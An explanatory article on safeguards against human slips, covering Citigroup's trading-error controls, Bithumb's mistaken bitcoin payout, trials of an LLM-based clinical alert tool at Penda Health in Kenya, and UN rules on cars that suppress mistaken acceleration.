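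The regulators' conclusion assumes, without discussion, that a hard block could have calculated the basket's total value. The soft block could not because of the missing price data, and a hard block might have had the same problem. PTE did produce a correct total for the final confirmation, so the data may have been available to it in another form. Still, a hard block should reject any basket it cannot value, because otherwise the fault that misled the trader could also disable the block.

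Another control, a hard block based on trading volume, would have stopped every order without needing a price. PTE had such a block, set at 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, for orders that went directly to exchanges. Orders that went through CitiSmart's algorithms had only the 30% soft block. A volume limit adjusts to each share because it compares the order with what the market normally absorbs, whereas a fixed sum may be far too high for a small company and too low for a large one.

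It is less clear why London had no limit on basket value. The FCA found that the firm had not extended New York's control to the version of PTE used in Europe, but neither regulator reports that the firm decided against doing so. The wider record suggests neglect rather than a judgement that the limit would do more harm than good. The PRA had criticised the firm's inconsistent controls in 2018, and in August 2020 it wrote to banks, including Citigroup, about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. Citigroup responded with a self-assessment that led to 59 planned improvements. In January 2022 the PRA complained that the assessment had not addressed some of its points about preventive controls. The firm also tested each trading system separately and never followed a mistaken order through all of them, which might have exposed the gap.

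Within four days of the error, the firm had cut the hard limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million and restored the 5% price limit. On 13 May, 11 days after the error, it added a $4 billion hard block on baskets and extended the 95% volume block to orders bound for CitiSmart. The FCA's list of changes doesn't include a redesign of the warning window. The FCA and the PRA fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The PRA's action was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the regulator.

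### What hard blocks cost

A hard block also stops large orders that the trader means to place. In May 2018 a client was moving shares from another bank to Citigroup, which planned to make the transfer by buying and selling the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each was above its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and got the first part, 2 million shares, into the closing auction. They did not see the rejected sale until the auction was over. Without a matching sale, the large purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

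The client's transfer was legitimate, so the exchange's block was a false intervention. But most of the damage came from resubmitting only half of a transaction whose parts depended on each other. PTE's hard blocks similarly split the 2022 basket, cancelling 58 orders and letting the other 291 proceed. Nobody wanted the original basket or the remainder. When orders depend on each other, it is usually safer to stop them all and ask.

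After the 2018 loss, Citigroup changed CitiSmart to keep orders within each exchange's size limit. This avoids false rejections, but an exchange's limit on single orders may no longer stop a mistaken order that arrives in pieces, so the firm has to check the total before it divides the order.

The regulators define a hard block as one that individual traders cannot override, so someone else could still be allowed to. After the 2018 loss, the firm took this approach to orders with no price limit, requiring a senior trading manager to approve them. If a manager can release a large order, a false block delays the trade rather than preventing it, though even a short delay can be expensive near a closing auction or when prices are moving fast. The regulators do not report how often New York's limit stopped legitimate baskets, so the disruption it caused is unknown, but a $58 million trade would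 have been far below the limit.

Limits that are too strict also encourage people to change them. In another Citigroup system, traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, including 31 increases, without knowing that company policy required approval. A limit that traders can raise themselves is effectively a soft block that shows no warning.

Hard blocks can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021 technicians switched off some redundant checks in the firm's order router, and a software bug disabled the control against duplicate orders at the same time. In May the router generated more than a million orders for one stock in about half an hour. The disabled control produced no alerts, so the exchange noticed the problem first.

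### Bithumb's missing checks

The Bithumb error of February 2026, in which an employee entered a prize payout in bitcoin instead of won, closely resembles Citigroup's. Both people typed the number they intended, but in the wrong unit. The Asia Business Daily describes another case, at the South Korean broker Samsung Securities in 2018. An employee entered a staff dividend of 1,000 shares per share instead of 1,000 won, which created 2.8 billion shares that did not exist, and some employees sold theirs. Asking people to confirm the number is a weak defence against this type of slip, because they meant to enter that number.

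Bithumb had no effective check of the payout against its holdings. It held 175 bitcoins of its own and about 42,600 belonging to customers, yet its system credited 620,000. Even a very loose hard block, on crediting more coins than the exchange held, would have stopped the payout. Such a block would almost never have interfered with a legitimate payout, because an exchange has no legitimate reason to give away coins it doesn't have. *'60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal' Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (Financial News, 2026) describes a parliamentary hearing at which a lawmaker asked whether the system could have credited 10 million bitcoins. Bithumb's chief executive, Lee Jae-won, replied that in theory it could.

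Lee also told the hearing that Bithumb had previously required several approvals for payments but had left that step out while upgrading its system, so one person's approval was enough. The exchange also had not set up a separate account for event payouts. An account holding only the prize money would have limited any error to the prize budget, without anyone having to choose a threshold or read a warning.

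A second approver might have caught the error, depending on what they saw. Someone who expected 620,000 won and saw 620,000 on the screen could have overlooked the unit, just as Citigroup's trader accepted a familiar-looking 58 million. Airline crews often fail to notice or challenge each other's errors, and a second approver looking at the same figures as the first person would not obviously do better. A second approval is more useful if the approver works from the original prize plan.

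Bithumb noticed the error at 7:20 p.m., about 20 minutes after the payout, according to Financial News' *Bithumb races to contain 'Bitcoin misallocation' fallout with 100 billion won fund* (2026). The available accounts don't explain what alerted the exchange. It compared its ledger with its holdings only once a day, so that check might not have found the error for hours. If the reported times are right, Bithumb noticed the error ten minutes before the price plunged but finished blocking the affected accounts five minutes after the plunge. The exchange detected the error reasonably quickly but had no automatic way to stop trades immediately.

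Bithumb recovered about 93% of the value of the coins that winners had already sold, and used company assets to cover the rest. It also promised to pay customers who had sold at depressed prices 110% of the difference. Like Bithumb, Citigroup could not undo completed sales. It could cancel its unsold orders, but the exchanges had already executed $1.4 billion of sales.

### What South Korea's regulators required

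The authorities inspected Bithumb and four other large exchanges between 10 February and 6 March. According to MLex's *South Korea tightens crypto-exchange controls after Bithumb mistaken payout* (2026), they found that all five held at least as much cryptocurrency as their books showed, but that Bithumb was not the only one with weak payout controls. The Korean journalist 채 (2026) reports in *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로* that four of the five paid out on one person's approval, four did not automatically compare payouts with the plan, and two did not keep a separate account for high-risk payments. Three compared their ledgers with their holdings only once a day.

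The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) sets out the remedies announced in April. Before a manual payout, software must compare its unit and quantity with the plan and block it if they differ. A third party must check the entry, and larger payments will need more approvals. Exchanges must also compare their ledgers with their holdings every five minutes and halt trading automatically if the mismatch is large. The commission planned to have the new rules in place by the end of April and the five-minute checks running by May.

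The comparison with the plan is the most important of these measures because it would have rejected the payout before any customer received a coin. A ledger check can shorten the time an error goes unnoticed but does not prevent it, as 채 points out. At Bithumb, a check every five minutes would probably have stopped trading well before the price fell. The regulators chose five minutes after considering how long each step of the check takes, the load on exchanges' computers and what the fastest exchanges already did.

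An automatic halt can also be wrong. If the comparison fails, or a delayed transfer looks like missing coins, the halt could stop trading for every customer, whereas wrongly blocking one prize payment only delays payment to a few winners. The commission therefore intends to define how large a mismatch must be before trading stops. For the same reason, it makes sense to require approval only for some payments. A manager can easily check an unusually large prize payment, but reviewing every small one would take time and might teach managers to approve without looking.

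The head of South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service told the February hearing that regulators had no legal power to enforce internal control standards at exchanges. A bill described by Herald would require exchanges to match ledgers and holdings in real time, with automatic restrictions when the two don't match. The supervisory service planned to begin sanctions proceedings against Bithumb after finishing its legal review. Bithumb has written its procedure for handling such incidents into its customer terms, according to 이데일리's *IPO 앞둔 빗썸, 사업·고객 관리 체계 손질…오지급 대응 조치도 강화* (2026).

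Exchanges could also delay when a payout becomes hard to reverse. If Bithumb had credited the prizes but prevented winners from selling or withdrawing them for an hour, it could have corrected the whole error in its own ledger. Winners of a promotional draw would have lost little by waiting. A trader offsetting a client's risk usually cannot wait that long, although Citigroup's algorithm had a similar effect because it sold slowly.

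## An AI that checks clinicians' decisions in Kenya

A fixed limit could have stopped the errors at Citigroup and Bithumb, because software can check whether a payment exceeds a budget. Medical decisions rarely allow such a simple check. Whether a feverish child needs an antibiotic depends on the history, the examination and the test results, much of which clinicians record as free text. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can process this text. Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, uses one to look for errors while the patient is still in the clinic.

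Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and usually works without a physician. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until the software, AI Consult, advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Two large studies that tested AI Consult at Penda in 2025 found better clinical records but did not show better patient outcomes.

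### From a button to a traffic light

Penda already had software that reminded clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year of the software's introduction, with help from other quality programmes. But fixed rules could not cover the variety of cases in a general clinic. In February 2024 Penda added the first version of AI Consult, which could comment on any case, but only if the clinician clicked a button during the visit and chose which part of the case to ask about.

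*A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* (Obong'o and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians used the tool in 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, with use rising from 4% to 47% over those months. Korom and colleagues put use at about 60%, perhaps at a later date. In interviews for the Obong'o study, some clinicians said they used the tool only for complex or ambiguous cases, and others said they used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfidence leads clinicians to underuse a tool they must ask for help. A clinician who hasn't noticed an error feels no need to ask, so a check that runs only on request will miss many of the cases where it would be most useful.

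The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs automatically. Whenever the clinician moves on from a section of the record, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medications, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Penda's instructions to the model include a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Yellow is therefore a warning, while red is a very mild soft block, since the clinician can acknowledge it and leave the decision unchanged.

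Penda had to experiment with the timing of the check. It first considered running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Even in a clinic, where the time to accident may be days, the best moment for a warning can pass within minutes. Penda also had to adjust what counted as serious enough for a red alert. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, trigger one because the diagnosis depends on them. Early versions also showed red for incomplete histories, but this happened so often that Penda relaxed the standard.

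### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. They report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. The software also ran silently for the comparison group, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

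To count errors, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing whether the clinician had used AI. They scored the history, investigations (such as laboratory tests), diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover the period from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

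| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| History | 17% | 32% |
| Investigations | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

These are relative reductions. The paper's figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, and a diagnostic error in about 35% without it and 29% with it. So the tool would prevent a treatment error in about one visit in 14, but roughly half of visits would still contain one.

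The ratings were not very consistent. When two physicians rated the same treatment, their scores differed by more than one point in a third of cases. This disagreement adds noise but does not favour either group, so it can't easily explain the reduction. A more serious concern is that clinicians with AI wrote longer notes (about 600 characters, compared with 490, by the end of the study), which could make the same care look better to someone who never met the patient. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers work for Penda.

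In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance. Penda measured how often a visit was "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the record still returned red. At first this happened in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, so the alerts were having little effect. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues, and told clinicians how their rates compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the AI and stayed at 40% among those without it.

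This suggests that the same alerts can have very different effects depending on how an organisation introduces them. But coaching may explain only part of the difference, because Penda was also repairing the software during the first month, when responses were often slow and red alerts did not always appear. Clinicians who knew that managers were tracking their rates also had a reason to write notes that would turn the alert green. Still, clinicians did seem to learn something, because the share of visits in which a first check returned red fell from 45% to 35%.

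The colours matched the physicians' ratings fairly well for diagnosis and treatment. Raters found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the final treatment alert was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. A green tick therefore did not guarantee a sound treatment plan, and about a third of the treatments left in red had no error that the raters considered meaningful. For investigations, the colour was almost unrelated to the error rate, which was 29% after red, 33% after yellow and 31% after green.

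Penda also called patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda's safety reports included one death in each group, and in both cases the model had produced red alerts that might have helped. Clinicians in the comparison group could not see the alerts, by design. The patient who died in the AI group was an infant with low oxygen levels who came during the first month, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

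### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

A more rigorous test of whether patients benefit began at Penda four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the final analysis included 9,347 of them.

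The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events qualified. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which patients had been in the AI group.

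Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. A value below 1 means lower odds of failure in the AI group, so the interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, though its results suggest a large harm is unlikely.

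The same panel reviewed 2,000 records and again preferred those written with AI. In the AI group, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high as in the control group, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Patients in the AI group spent about 15 US cents less on antibiotics, and the model cost 4 cents per patient. Clinicians with AI spent about three minutes longer on each visit in the 2025 study, but in the trial the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

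### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI (an odds ratio of about 1.08), but after adjustment the odds of failure were lower with AI. This can happen when the two groups see different patients. For example, clinic A might treat sicker people than clinic B, while the AI reduces failures at both.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
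| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

In this invented example, the AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because three-quarters of its patients come from the clinic where failure is more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

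The real trial was similarly uneven, because it randomised clinicians rather than patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the control group. At Pipeline, 90 were in the AI group and 585 in the control group. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was. Differences between clinicians could have the same effect, since one busy clinician with many failures can shift a group's raw rate. The paper does not give failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

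The adjusted ratio is the better estimate because it accounts for differences unrelated to the AI, but it depends on a statistical model fitted to only 196 failures. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

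The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 alerts and mostly so in 424, or 92% in total. It was neutral about 40 and considered 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Sound advice can still interrupt clinicians unnecessarily. Njeri found the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. One clinician in the 2025 study complained of red alerts about injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

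Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged their response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, clinicians had followed at least some of the advice in the other 484. They had probably followed only part of it in most of these, since the panel would have had little reason to criticise a clinician for fully following sound advice. The usual problem was therefore that clinicians acted on some of the advice and left the rest, rather than dismissing the alerts unread, as Citigroup's trader did with hundreds of warnings.

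Some of those 716 responses may have been more sensible than they looked. A drug may have been out of stock, or the patient may have refused a test, without the clinician recording it. The panel worked from the records and had also seen the AI's advice, so any departure from that advice may have looked like an error.

Clinicians have long ignored alerts from ordinary prescribing software, which typically applies fixed rules, such as flagging any two drugs that can interact, with little regard for the patient's circumstances. In the 2006 review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Penda's clinicians completely ignored only 23% of the red alerts that the panel reviewed, but they did not fully comply with 80%. Neither figure is directly comparable with those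 override rates, because an override is a single click, whereas the panel compared the advice with the final record.

A language model can take more of the patient's circumstances into account than a fixed rule, but it can still raise many false alarms. In 2025 *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested this approach on 91 prescribing errors in 40 written cases. A pharmacist working with the model did better than either alone, and was 1.5 times as accurate as an unaided pharmacist on errors that could cause serious harm. Yet 43% of the errors the pharmacist and model flagged together were false alarms (a precision of 0.57). Precision could be lower in a real hospital, where most prescriptions are correct.

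### Why better records may not mean healthier patients

One explanation is that the trial was too small. Its sample size assumed a 50% reduction in treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13%. If failures fell in the same proportion as errors, the rate would drop from 2% to about 1.74%. Under the trial's assumptions about statistical power and clustering, detecting that difference would take roughly 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, gave Michigan Public a figure of about 139,000.

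Many of the errors may also have made no difference. Physicians found a treatment error in about half of the visits in the first study, yet treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the trial, at largely the same clinics. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out that many conditions in primary care get better by themselves. A patient given an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will probably recover anyway. The patient may even be more satisfied, since patients in the first study who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3%).

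A third possibility is that clinicians didn't act on the alerts often enough to help patients. The trial added no incentives to follow them, whereas the coaching in the first study had roughly halved the number of visits left in red. The control group may also have benefited indirectly. Clinicians from both groups worked in the same clinics, where they could exchange ideas, and some of the control group may have learned from the tool during the earlier study. Either effect would make any benefit from the tool look smaller than it was.

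The AI may also have improved the records more than the care. The panel preferred the AI group's notes, but checks of particular decisions showed no clear improvement. Among feverish patients, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group received correct antibiotic treatment, which included receiving none when none was needed. Rates of testing before malaria treatment and of referral for malnourished children were also similar. These subgroups were small, so modest improvements could have gone unnoticed.

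*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Nigeria, tested the difference between records and care more directly. At two clinics in Kano, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and could then revise the plan. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, then compared the plans from before and after the comments without being told which was which.

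The health workers liked the comments and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the physicians who had examined the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans and almost as many of the revised ones. Academic physicians, who saw only the written records, saw much more improvement. For 59 patients whose plans both groups rated, the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points according to the academics but by less than 4 points according to the treating physicians, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. Laboratory tests supported the treating physicians' view. With AI, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more disease.

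The treating physicians may have been wrong. Much of the disagreement was about patients with high blood pressure, and the academics, who had more training, may have better understood the long-term risk. The 59 patients were also a selected group that included those whose original plans looked most harmful. Still, a reviewer who sees only the record cannot know what the health worker failed to ask or notice. Both Kenyan studies relied on such reviewers to judge the quality of decisions, so the Nigerian result is a reason to treat their error reductions with caution.

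The Nigerian study also found that health workers were poor at separating good advice from bad. About 53% of all recommendations would have brought a plan closer to the treating physician's, compared with 58% of those the health workers followed, which is only slightly better than choosing at random. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found a similar weakness when they reviewed 1,469 records from the on-request version of AI Consult. The model gave harmful advice in 115 cases, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final record. On the other hand, clinicians fully removed a risk from their original notes in 118 cases. Leaving the final decision to the clinician provides some protection, but less than it might seem.

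Specialists may be better at filtering advice. In a 2026 randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists made fewer errors overall with help from AMIE, Google's experimental medical AI. They reported clinically significant hallucinations (details the model had made up) in 6.5% of its responses, but that figure leaves out any they failed to notice.

Finally, 14 days may be too short to see the benefit, since untreated high blood pressure, for example, can take years to cause a stroke. But a longer trial would help only if the AI led to more diagnosis or treatment of such conditions, and the Kenyan trial showed no sign of this. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults in the AI group and 5.5% in the control group, and started treatment in 17% and 24% of those cases, respectively. These differences could be due to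 chance. Longer follow-up would be more informative for rare findings like the heart defect in Njeri's patient. Without the alert, the boy would have gone home with a diagnosis of a cold, and if the cold had cleared up within two weeks, the trial would probably have counted his visit as a success.

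## Cars that ignore a mistaken press on the accelerator

Penda's clinicians can usually correct a treatment plan until the patient leaves, but a driver who presses the accelerator instead of the brake, with a wall just ahead, has about a second to correct the mistake. Some cars therefore cut the power without waiting for the driver to confirm. They have to infer whether the press was a mistake from little more than how the pedal moves, the car's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle.

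### Why drivers keep pressing

Pedal error is a slip, because the driver rightly intends to brake but presses the wrong pedal. Japan Today's *All cars in Japan to have systems preventing accidents* describes a case from Hokkaido in June 2025. A driver in her 90s hit the accelerator by mistake, left a parking lot, struck a car in the street, drove over a kerb and up an embankment, and hit the side of a Starbucks. Nobody was hurt. The route suggests the error lasted several seconds, even though it must have been obvious that the car wasn't slowing down.

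A driver who presses the accelerator thinking it is the brake may blame the car's surge on the brakes rather than on their own mistake. Drivers naturally press harder when the brakes feel weak, and the extra acceleration then seems to confirm that the brakes have failed.

Canadian investigations of cars that supposedly accelerated by themselves support this account. In *The Use of Event Data Recorders in the Analysis of Unintended Acceleration*, Lehouillier, Holmes and German describe an earlier study based on vehicle inspections and in-depth interviews. It found that drivers were pushing hard on the accelerator while believing they were braking fully, and that the vehicles' control systems had not malfunctioned. Event data recorders now provide a better check than interviews with drivers, who may sincerely remember braking when they didn't. The recorders store measurements such as speed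 and pedal position from the last seconds before a crash.

### How often it happens, and to whom

The South Korean insurer Samsung Fire reported between 1,684 and 2,198 pedal-error crashes a year from 2019 to 2023, in a presentation by Jongsoon Lim. These are probably the company's own claims, in which case the national total is higher. About 48% of the crashes happened in or around parking spaces, 30% while driving or turning at junctions, and 22% in congestion or while slowing and stopping. A system that works only when the car starts from rest would therefore miss many of them.

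UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal. It also gives a projection that drivers over 75 would make up just over 9% of the country's drivers in 2025, up from 4% in 2009. If the eightfold risk applies to that group, they would account for about 44% of pedal errors. Younger drivers would still make more than half, which is a reason to fit the system to every car, not just those older people drive.

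The same article reports that seven out of eight British cases involved automatics. Manual gearboxes have long been common in Britain, so the risk is probably higher in automatics. One likely reason is that drivers of manual cars press the clutch when they stop, which disconnects the engine from the wheels even if the other foot is on the wrong pedal.

### How a car guesses what the driver meant

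An obstacle close ahead is strong evidence that a hard press on the accelerator is a mistake, because few drivers want full power with a wall a metre ahead. The same press on an empty slip road is probably deliberate. Low speed is also useful evidence, because it suggests that the driver is parking or pulling away, and people usually press the accelerator gently then.

The speed of the press may also help a car recognize a mistake. In *Driver's Pedal Control for Detecting Pedal Misapplication*, Natsume, Shen and Hirose (2025) had people in a driving simulator follow a car that repeatedly sped up and slowed down. The drivers pressed the brake faster than the accelerator, so a very fast press on the accelerator might be a braking movement on the wrong pedal. But following another car gives people little reason to accelerate hard, so the experiment doesn't show how often drivers would press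 the accelerator just as fast on purpose.

Cars already on sale detect obstacles with ultrasonic sensors, cameras or radar in various combinations, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. How well the sensors work may depend on what is in front of them. Japan's new-car assessment programme has tested existing systems with a glass target, and Canada planned to measure how ultrasonic sensors respond to different materials.

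When the system detects a probable error, it blocks the acceleration by limiting the engine or motor's power, and it warns the driver. Some cars also apply the brakes at low speed, which is a takeover. The warning is still useful after the block because the driver may not realise which pedal they are pressing and must lift their foot before they can drive normally.

### What UN Regulation 175 requires

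Japan proposed an international rule for such systems in 2022. The discussion, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022), quickly turned to the driver's authority. Sweden's representative asked whether rules on automatic emergency braking could deal with the problem. The representative of the carmakers' association OICA pointed out that regulators had not yet accepted overriding the driver even in relatively simple systems such as emergency braking. A braking system that gives way whenever the driver presses the accelerator will also give way to a mistaken press. Germany's representative argued that pedal-error systems needed regulation because they might override the driver.

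The resulting rule, UN Regulation 175, took effect on 23 June 2025. UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 175* lists 59 parties, including the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Each government decides whether and when to make the system compulsory. An amended version of the rule followed on 11 January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Entry into force* (2026).

In the basic test, the car stands 1.0 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle and the tester presses the accelerator all the way down. According to *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要*, a summary from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), the car passes if it does not hit the obstacle, or if it hits it at a speed no higher than 8 km/h and at least 30% lower than the car would have reached with no obstacle there.

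Suppose a car accelerates at a constant 4 metres per second squared, which is plausible for a family car at full power. Its speed after a distance *d* is the square root of 2 × 4 × *d*. Starting 1.5 metres from the wall, it would hit the wall at 12.5 km/h after about 0.9 seconds without intervention. A 30% reduction would leave 8.7 km/h, so the 8 km/h limit is the stricter condition. Starting 1.0 metre away, it would hit at about 10 km/h after 0.7 seconds, and the 30% condition would require it to slow to about 7 km/h. Cutting the speed by 30% removes about half the energy of the impact, which could prevent a great deal of damage, but a car that passes the test may still hit a pedestrian.

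The amendment extended the rule to light goods vehicles and added pedestrians to the obstacles. It also added a test for a creeping car, an automatic that rolls slowly forward when the driver releases the brake. A creeping car passes if it avoids the obstacle or if the system suppresses acceleration by the moment of impact. In the ministry's summary, the second option has no maximum impact speed, so it is a weaker requirement than the one for a standing car.

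If drivers can switch the function off, the regulation requires a display showing that it is off and sets conditions for reactivating it. Without that display, someone who borrows the car might rely on protection that another driver has disabled.

Japan is introducing the two versions in stages. MLIT gives the dates for the original version in *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準の概要* and for the amendment in *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置の基準を強化します！* (2026).

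| | Original version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles without a clutch pedal | Passenger cars for fewer than ten people | Also goods vehicles up to 3.5 tonnes |
| Obstacles | Vehicles and walls | Vehicles, walls and pedestrians |
| State of the car before the press | Standing | Standing or creeping |
| Compulsory in Japan for new models | September 2028 (imports: September 2029) | September 2030 |
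| Compulsory in Japan for models already in production | No date | September 2032 |

Owners do not have to modify cars already on the road by any of these dates. Retrofit devices are available for older cars, and Japan has certified them under separate rules. MLIT's *急発進等抑制装置に係る先行個別認定の追加募集について* (2020) distinguishes devices that act only when they detect an obstacle from simpler ones with no obstacle sensor. The simpler devices can act when a car is about to speed across an open car park, but they do so on less evidence that the driver pressed the accelerator by mistake.

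### Little evidence yet from real crashes

It is too early to know how many crashes the regulation will prevent. As of May 2026, no car had been certified under it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026). Many cars have a similar system, but manufacturers define its performance differently, so one maker's results would not necessarily apply to another's cars.

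Claims about the benefits have come mainly from supporters of the rule. In 2022, Japan's representative argued for making the systems compulsory, and the United States' representative asked for data on costs and benefits. In March 2026, a UN group's draft list of research questions still included accident data and the cost of the systems. MLIT expects the amendment to reduce crashes further but gives no estimate. Samsung Fire's figures indicate how large the problem is but not whether the technology reduces it.

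A pilot project in Busan, South Korea, may help a little. Busan Metropolitan City's *Busan to Launch Pilot Project for Pedal Misapplication Prevention Devices* (2026) announced support for fitting devices to 200 taxis with older drivers, who must submit their driving records for a year. The Korea Transportation Safety Authority will analyse the results. The sample is probably too small to measure a change in crashes. Even if one taxi in a thousand had a pedal-error crash each year, 200 taxis would have one every five years on average. The records could still show how often the devices intervene, but the authority would need to know what each driver was trying to do to separate correct interventions from false ones.

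Canadian evidence suggests that the regulation's minimum requirements leave out many serious cases. Transport Canada examined recorder data from 14 pedal-error crashes and found that the regulation would not have required the system to act in any of them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ACPE* (2026). According to minutes of an earlier UN meeting, also published by GlobalAutoRegs, the system would have acted in "only a few". The regulation might not have covered the Hokkaido crash either, because the driver crossed a street before reaching the building and may have had nothing within 1.5 metres when she first pressed the pedal.

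Fourteen crashes are a small sample, and investigators may be more likely to examine severe crashes than minor ones, such as a bump against a garage wall. The regulation also sets only a minimum, so a car may intervene in situations that the test doesn't cover. Transport Canada compared a Tesla Model 3, a Subaru Forester and a Toyota Crown Signia in the UN tests and in recreations of six real crashes. The recreations are useful because a car designed to pass at 1.0 and 1.5 metres might behave differently at 3 metres.

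### When the driver really wants full power

Letting the system act at greater distances and higher speeds could counter more mistaken presses, but it could also block more deliberate acceleration. Drivers have more legitimate reasons to accelerate hard in those conditions, such as joining a motorway or crossing a junction during a gap in traffic.

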